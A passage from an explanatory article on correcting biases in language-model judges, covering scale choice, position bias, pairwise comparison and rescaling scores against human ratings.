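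Landesberg also asked the judge for a range that should contain the true score 95% of the time. The ranges contained it only 74% of the time, but their width still helped identify which prompts to send to a more reliable source of labels. Letting that source decide the quarter of prompts with the widest ranges achieved 26% of the improvement possible with the best selection of prompts. Selecting prompts by the smallest gap between the top two scores achieved only 5%, because that gap was nearly always zero.

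### Changing the scale

Number scales carry associations from models' training text, where five stars usually means good. This can skew ratings when a high number is supposed to mean something bad. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked models to rate how sexist a text was. *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* (Padolsey) reports that the same text averaged 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5 and 3.17 on a scale from A to E.

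The letters produced a more severe rating, but the comparison does not show that it was more accurate. The letter scale also put the most sexist option first (A), so the order of the options may have mattered as much as the letters. In the earlier experiments with chatbot answers, replacing digits with letters changed many individual scores but left most judges' overall distributions about the same. The large effect here may therefore be specific to ratings of bad qualities.

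The order in which a prompt lists the scores can by itself affect which score a model gives. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats a scoring guide as a multiple-choice question and finds that models are more likely to choose options in certain positions. Shuffling the list a few times and combining the results reduced the error for most models. It improved agreement with human scores mainly for models with a strong position bias, so an evaluator should measure that bias before making the extra requests.

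*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had twelve graduate students and six models rate 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The average human and model scores agreed best on the scale of 0 to 5 and worst on 0 to 10, though the best scale varied between tasks. Raters could use fractions on all three scales, so a shorter scale did not force them to be less precise. The measure of agreement depends on how close the scores are as well as whether they put items in the same order, so the result is a better guide for setting a pass mark than for ranking items.

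Sato and colleagues compared changing the range with two other remedies for the clustering they had found in aligned models. They tested each remedy on English-to-German translations and English grammar corrections.

The simplest method was to raise the temperature, which evens out the probabilities before the program draws a score. This reduced clustering but did not generally improve accuracy. On the translations, correlation with the human scores was highest at each model's default temperature, which was 1.0 for Gemma and 0.7 for the other three. A higher temperature makes rare scores more frequent for every item, whether or not the item deserves them.

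Their second remedy, distribution calibration, averaged ten scores drawn for each item, weighting each score by how common it was among people divided by how common it was in the model's output. If a judge gave far too many 8s, each 8 counted for less in the average. The weighting has no effect when all ten scores for an item are 8s, since the average is still 8.

The third was to replace the original range of 0 to 9 with 1 to 5 or 1 to 100. The table shows the correlations with human scores on the grammar corrections.

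| Model | 0 to 9 | 0 to 9, calibrated | 1 to 5 | 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Mistral | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Qwen 2 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Sato and colleagues conclude that changing the range is the most promising of the three methods. The table supports this for three models, but Qwen did best on the original range. On the translations, the range of 1 to 100 raised Gemma's correlation from 0.08 to 0.14, which is still poor. Llama did better with calibration (0.38) than with any of the ranges.

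Picking the best of three ranges after seeing the results also makes the gain look larger than it would be on new data. No range was best in every case, so an evaluator needs some human scores to choose one. Less clustering does not necessarily mean better judging. Calibration cut the kurtosis of Llama's grammar scores from 3.5 to 1.0 but removed almost all their correlation with the human scores.

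### Correcting for favourite numbers

If a model tends to produce certain numbers regardless of what it is judging, the same tendency should appear when it is asked for a random number. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) asked models for random numbers within the scoring range, recorded the probability of each, and used these probabilities to correct the scores the models gave to real items.

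Write *p*(*y*) for the judge's probability of score *y*, *R*(*y*) for its probability when it is asked for a random number, and *U* for an equal share, such as 0.2 on a five-point scale. The corrected probability is proportional to

*p*(*y*) × (*U* / *R*(*y*))^λ

where λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a model picks 4 half the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 5, and picks each of the others 12.5% of the time. With λ = 1, the correction multiplies the probability of a 4 by 0.4 and the others by 1.6.

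| Score for one essay | 3 | 4 | 5 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 3.80 |
| After correction | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 3.64 |

The most likely score changes from 4 to 3, and the average changes less. The researchers used the weighted average in all their tests, so the correction had to improve on a method that already uses the whole distribution.

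They tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on four tasks. They requested the random number either on its own or after the instructions for the judging task. They also compared the method with contextual calibration, an older technique that measures a model's preferences by giving it an empty input such as "N/A". The table shows the average rank correlation with human scores.

| Task | No correction | Random numbers | Random numbers after task instructions | Contextual calibration |
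|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Coherence of summaries | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

The largest average gain was on sentence similarity, and it came mostly from Llama, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47. Without Llama, the average rose from about 0.75 to 0.78. The gain on summaries was more evenly spread, with four of the five models improving.

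The correction did little for helpfulness ratings. All the models except one gave most replies a 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, although 4 was the most common human score. When asked for random numbers, they did not favour 3, so the correction treated 3 as a number they chose too rarely and made it even more likely. The method removes only a model's preference for certain numbers in random draws, which can have different causes from its preference for certain scores when rating chatbot replies.

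Asato and colleagues attribute the failure to the models' limited ability. That may explain why the correlations were already so low, but a correction in the wrong direction would be a problem for a stronger model too. The method also needs access to the token probabilities and some human scores to choose λ. Allowing a stronger correction lowered the average correlation on summaries from 0.38 to 0.31.

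### Comparing items side by side

A judge comparing two answers doesn't have to decide what a 3 or a 4 means. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) explains why switching to comparisons can help more than adding items to a test. When judges score with a generic guide, they may disagree about which systems are better overall, and that disagreement remains however many items each judge scores. With side-by-side comparisons, it shrank to almost nothing relative to the real differences between systems. Better instructions also helped ordinary scoring. The scoring prompt that comes with MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, raised the limit on reliability from 0.62 to 0.80.

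In Landesberg's experiment with pairs, choosing by separate scores achieved 21.1% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice, while choosing by side-by-side verdicts achieved 61.2%. The pairs included 500 very easy ones, which raised both figures. Accuracy rose from 66.3% for pairs with small differences to 94.1% for pairs with large ones.

The advantage did not carry over to a stricter test with four replies per prompt, in which the judge compared every possible pair.

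| Judge | Prompts | Improvement from separate scores | Improvement from comparing all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

Comparing all the pairs also used more than twice as many tokens. The samples are small, though, and comparison did better, at 51.3% against 20.7%, in an incomplete set of comparisons on many more prompts. The safest conclusion is that a judge that compares two replies well may still choose poorly among four, so evaluators should test the exact procedure they plan to use.

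Comparing every pair among *n* items takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 45 for 10 items and 4,950 for 100. Running each pair in both orders doubles this. Rating a few items together in one prompt takes fewer prompts, but it did not produce more low grades for chief executives.

Some of the apparent advantage of comparison may come from where the scores lie on the scale. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested both approaches on academic papers. Comparison agreed better with human scores at first, but the advantage disappeared after recalibration. The two approaches had ranked the papers about equally well. An evaluator with enough human scores to recalibrate might therefore get the same benefit without the extra comparisons.

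#### Order effects

Comparing answers introduces a position bias that scoring them separately does not. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, being first gave an answer an average advantage of 8.6 percentage points, and 25 points in the worst case. The average advantage was 1.23 times the typical difference the evaluation was meant to detect. The Collective Intelligence Project found the opposite preference. Across eight models, the second response won about 61% of the time. Because the direction varies, an evaluator cannot correct for the bias by subtracting a fixed amount.

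Telling the judge to be fair does not reliably reduce its bias. Padolsey found that an instruction to avoid position bias increased the judge's preference for the second option by more than five percentage points with one style of label, and had different effects with other styles. Neutral labels such as "ID_123" reduced the preference by four to seven points but often did not remove it.

The usual solution to position bias is to run each comparison in both orders. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) did this for 1,120 pairs of answers. Swapping the order failed to reverse the verdict for 25% of the pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% with a small Qwen model and 76% with Llama 3 8B. Averaging the two orders cancels a constant preference for one position, but it can't recover information from a judge that nearly always picks the same position.

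Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that such inconsistency makes judges look worse than they are. Their argument uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into a ranking. If two items have strengths *a* and *b*, the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*)))

When two items differ in strength by 0.2, the better one wins 55% of the time, so two independent verdicts disagree about half the time. When they differ by 3, the better one wins 95% of the time and two verdicts disagree 9% of the time. Most inconsistency therefore occurs between items of nearly equal strength, where a mistake hardly changes the ranking. In a simulation and on two collections of human-rated texts, the usual consistency measures only weakly predicted how accurately a judge ranked the items.

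This is reassuring for someone ranking a hundred essays but much less so for someone awarding a prize, since the two best essays are likely to be close in quality. It also applies only to random error. A judge that always favours longer answers could be perfectly consistent and still produce a bad ranking.

#### Forcing a choice

An evaluator can forbid ties. This helps when the judge can tell the items apart but tends to call them equal. If the items really are equal, the judge has to choose on some other basis, such as their order or length. One of two identical essays would then be named the winner, and anyone who saw only the result would take it for a real difference.

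Landesberg saw a similar effect after adding reply length to a formula for adjusting scores. Length broke many ties, and the measure of improvement for the selected replies rose slightly, by 2.6 percentage points. But when two replies' adjusted scores differed, the higher-scoring reply was the better one less often than before, by 3.7 points, which means that much of the new detail in the scores was unrelated to quality.

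A low tie rate is therefore not enough. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) suggests counting ties separately for different kinds of pairs. If two answers are equally good but one displays more citations, a tie is correct and shows that the judge ignored the extra citations. If one answer supports its conclusion more fully, a tie is wrong because the judge missed a real difference. An evaluator can build a few dozen pairs of each kind and check that a remedy reduces only the wrong ties.

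If a format doesn't allow ties, evaluators can partly make up for this by counting a verdict as a tie when it reverses after the options swap order. As in the search experiments, these ties mix indecision with position bias.

### Rescaling against human scores

Rescaling changes scores after the judge has given them, unlike scored examples in a prompt, which influence the judge beforehand. The evaluator collects human scores for a sample of items, works out how they relate to the judge's scores, and uses that relationship to convert all later scores, without changing the judge itself.

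Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, compared 17 such methods on five collections of texts with four judges, including GPT-5 and the open model Kimi K3. The method that did best overall, quantile matching, looks up what share of the judge's scores are at or below a given score and replaces it with the human score at the same point in the human distribution. Here is an invented example:

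| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human scores | 20% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Judge's scores | 0% | 0% | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| After quantile matching | 20% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 30% |

The judge's 3s become 1s, because 20% of the judge's scores are at or below 3 and 20% of people's scores are at or below 1. Its 4s become 3s and its 5s stay as they are. With a pass mark of 4, the conversion lowers the judge's pass rate from 80% to 30%, the same as people's. With a pass mark of 3, the converted scores still pass too many items, 80% compared with people's 55%, because the rule turns every 4 into a 3, including those that deserved a 2.

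In the real results, quantile matching reduced the typical error by 31%, to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, and raised the share of exact matches to 55%. It left the median rank correlation with human scores at 0.494. A rule that preserves the order of the scores cannot improve their ranking, which is also why stretching the scores did not help select the best reply in Landesberg's test.

#### Matching the spread or predicting the score

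Whether the converted scores should be as spread out as the human ones depends on their use. If the judge's scores have a correlation of *r* with the human scores and the human scores have a variance of *v*, matching the human average and spread gives an average squared error of 2*v*(1 − *r*). The best straight-line prediction has a narrower spread and an error of *v*(1 − *r*²). When *r* is 0.5, these errors are *v* and 0.75*v*. Giving every item the average human score also has an error of *v*, so at this correlation, matching the spread is no better by this measure than ignoring the items.

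Matching the spread gets the overall distribution right, while prediction keeps individual squared errors small. Subasic and colleagues measured absolute error, which gives large mistakes less weight than squared error does, and found that quantile matching came within 0.01 of the best method.

Isotonic regression is a common predictive method. It replaces each judge score with the average human score for the items that received it, and merges neighbouring scores if their averages are in the wrong order. This can create new ties. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used it to correct a jury of language models that graded medical diagnoses more strictly than experts did. The 330 expert evaluations were enough to remove the average difference, but the range of scores became narrower. The paper attributes the narrowing to the scale's upper limit, since every score rose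 and none could exceed 5. Predicting from imperfect information would also narrow the range.

#### How many human scores are enough?

Rescaling needs fewer labels than one might expect. In the comparison by Subasic and colleagues, using all the labels instead of a tenth of them reduced the error by only 4.3% for methods that learn from all their labels at once. For methods that learn from one label at a time, stopping after 200 labels typically left the error 5 to 6% above the run's lowest, and stopping after 100 left it about 9% above.

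More flexible correction methods need more human scores. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a simple linear correction with a neural network that can reshape the whole distribution of the judge's scores. With 100 human scores, the linear correction matched the distribution of human scores better and was equally accurate on single items. With 1,500, the network was better on every measure. Both methods kept the average within 0.08 points of the human average, so a small sample is enough if the aim is only to correct leniency or severity.

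The type of task mattered more than the method or the number of labels. None of the 17 methods worked well on BiGGen Bench, a test in which each item has its own scoring guide. A score of 4 may be too generous for one kind of item and too harsh for another, and one conversion rule can't correct both. Evaluators should therefore fit a separate rule for each task and each quality being scored, and refit it when the judge or prompt changes.

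Rescaling can also make a cheaper judge more useful. Before rescaling, GPT-OSS-20B's average error was well above GPT-5's, and afterwards it was only 0.023 points higher. This helps when reporting average scores, but it does not mean that the smaller model ranks items as well as the larger one.

### Choosing a remedy

For ranking, the best place to start is the probability-weighted average score, which can separate tied items and takes almost no extra computation. If ties remain near the top, the evaluator can compare just those items side by side, in both orders. Padolsey prefers to score each item separately against well-defined criteria, even for rankings, because changing only the comparison prompt reshuffled one model's ranking of haiku. An evaluator can check for this problem by repeating a sample of comparisons with a reworded prompt.

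When scores are used for a cut-off, their level matters most, and the most direct remedy is to rescale them against 100 to 200 human scores. The evaluator should rescale weighted averages rather than the whole numbers the model prints, so that the pass mark can fall between two items that would both have printed as 3. The human sample should include many items near the pass mark, where a small error can change the decision. Side-by-side comparison can't set a pass mark by itself, since the better of two essays may still deserve to fail.

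Contested questions need different treatment because they may have no correct score. As with the car ban, a probability-weighted average can turn firm answers on both sides into a middling one. Reporting the probability of each answer preserves the split, though these probabilities describe the model, not public opinion. Rescaling requires choosing whose scores to use as the standard, and forcing a choice removes the neutral option that changed GPT-4o's answers so much.

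When a model judges two texts on a contested question, the prompt should ask which is better argued and allow a tie. Besides presenting the texts in both orders, the evaluator can switch which side has the stronger text, as suggested earlier.
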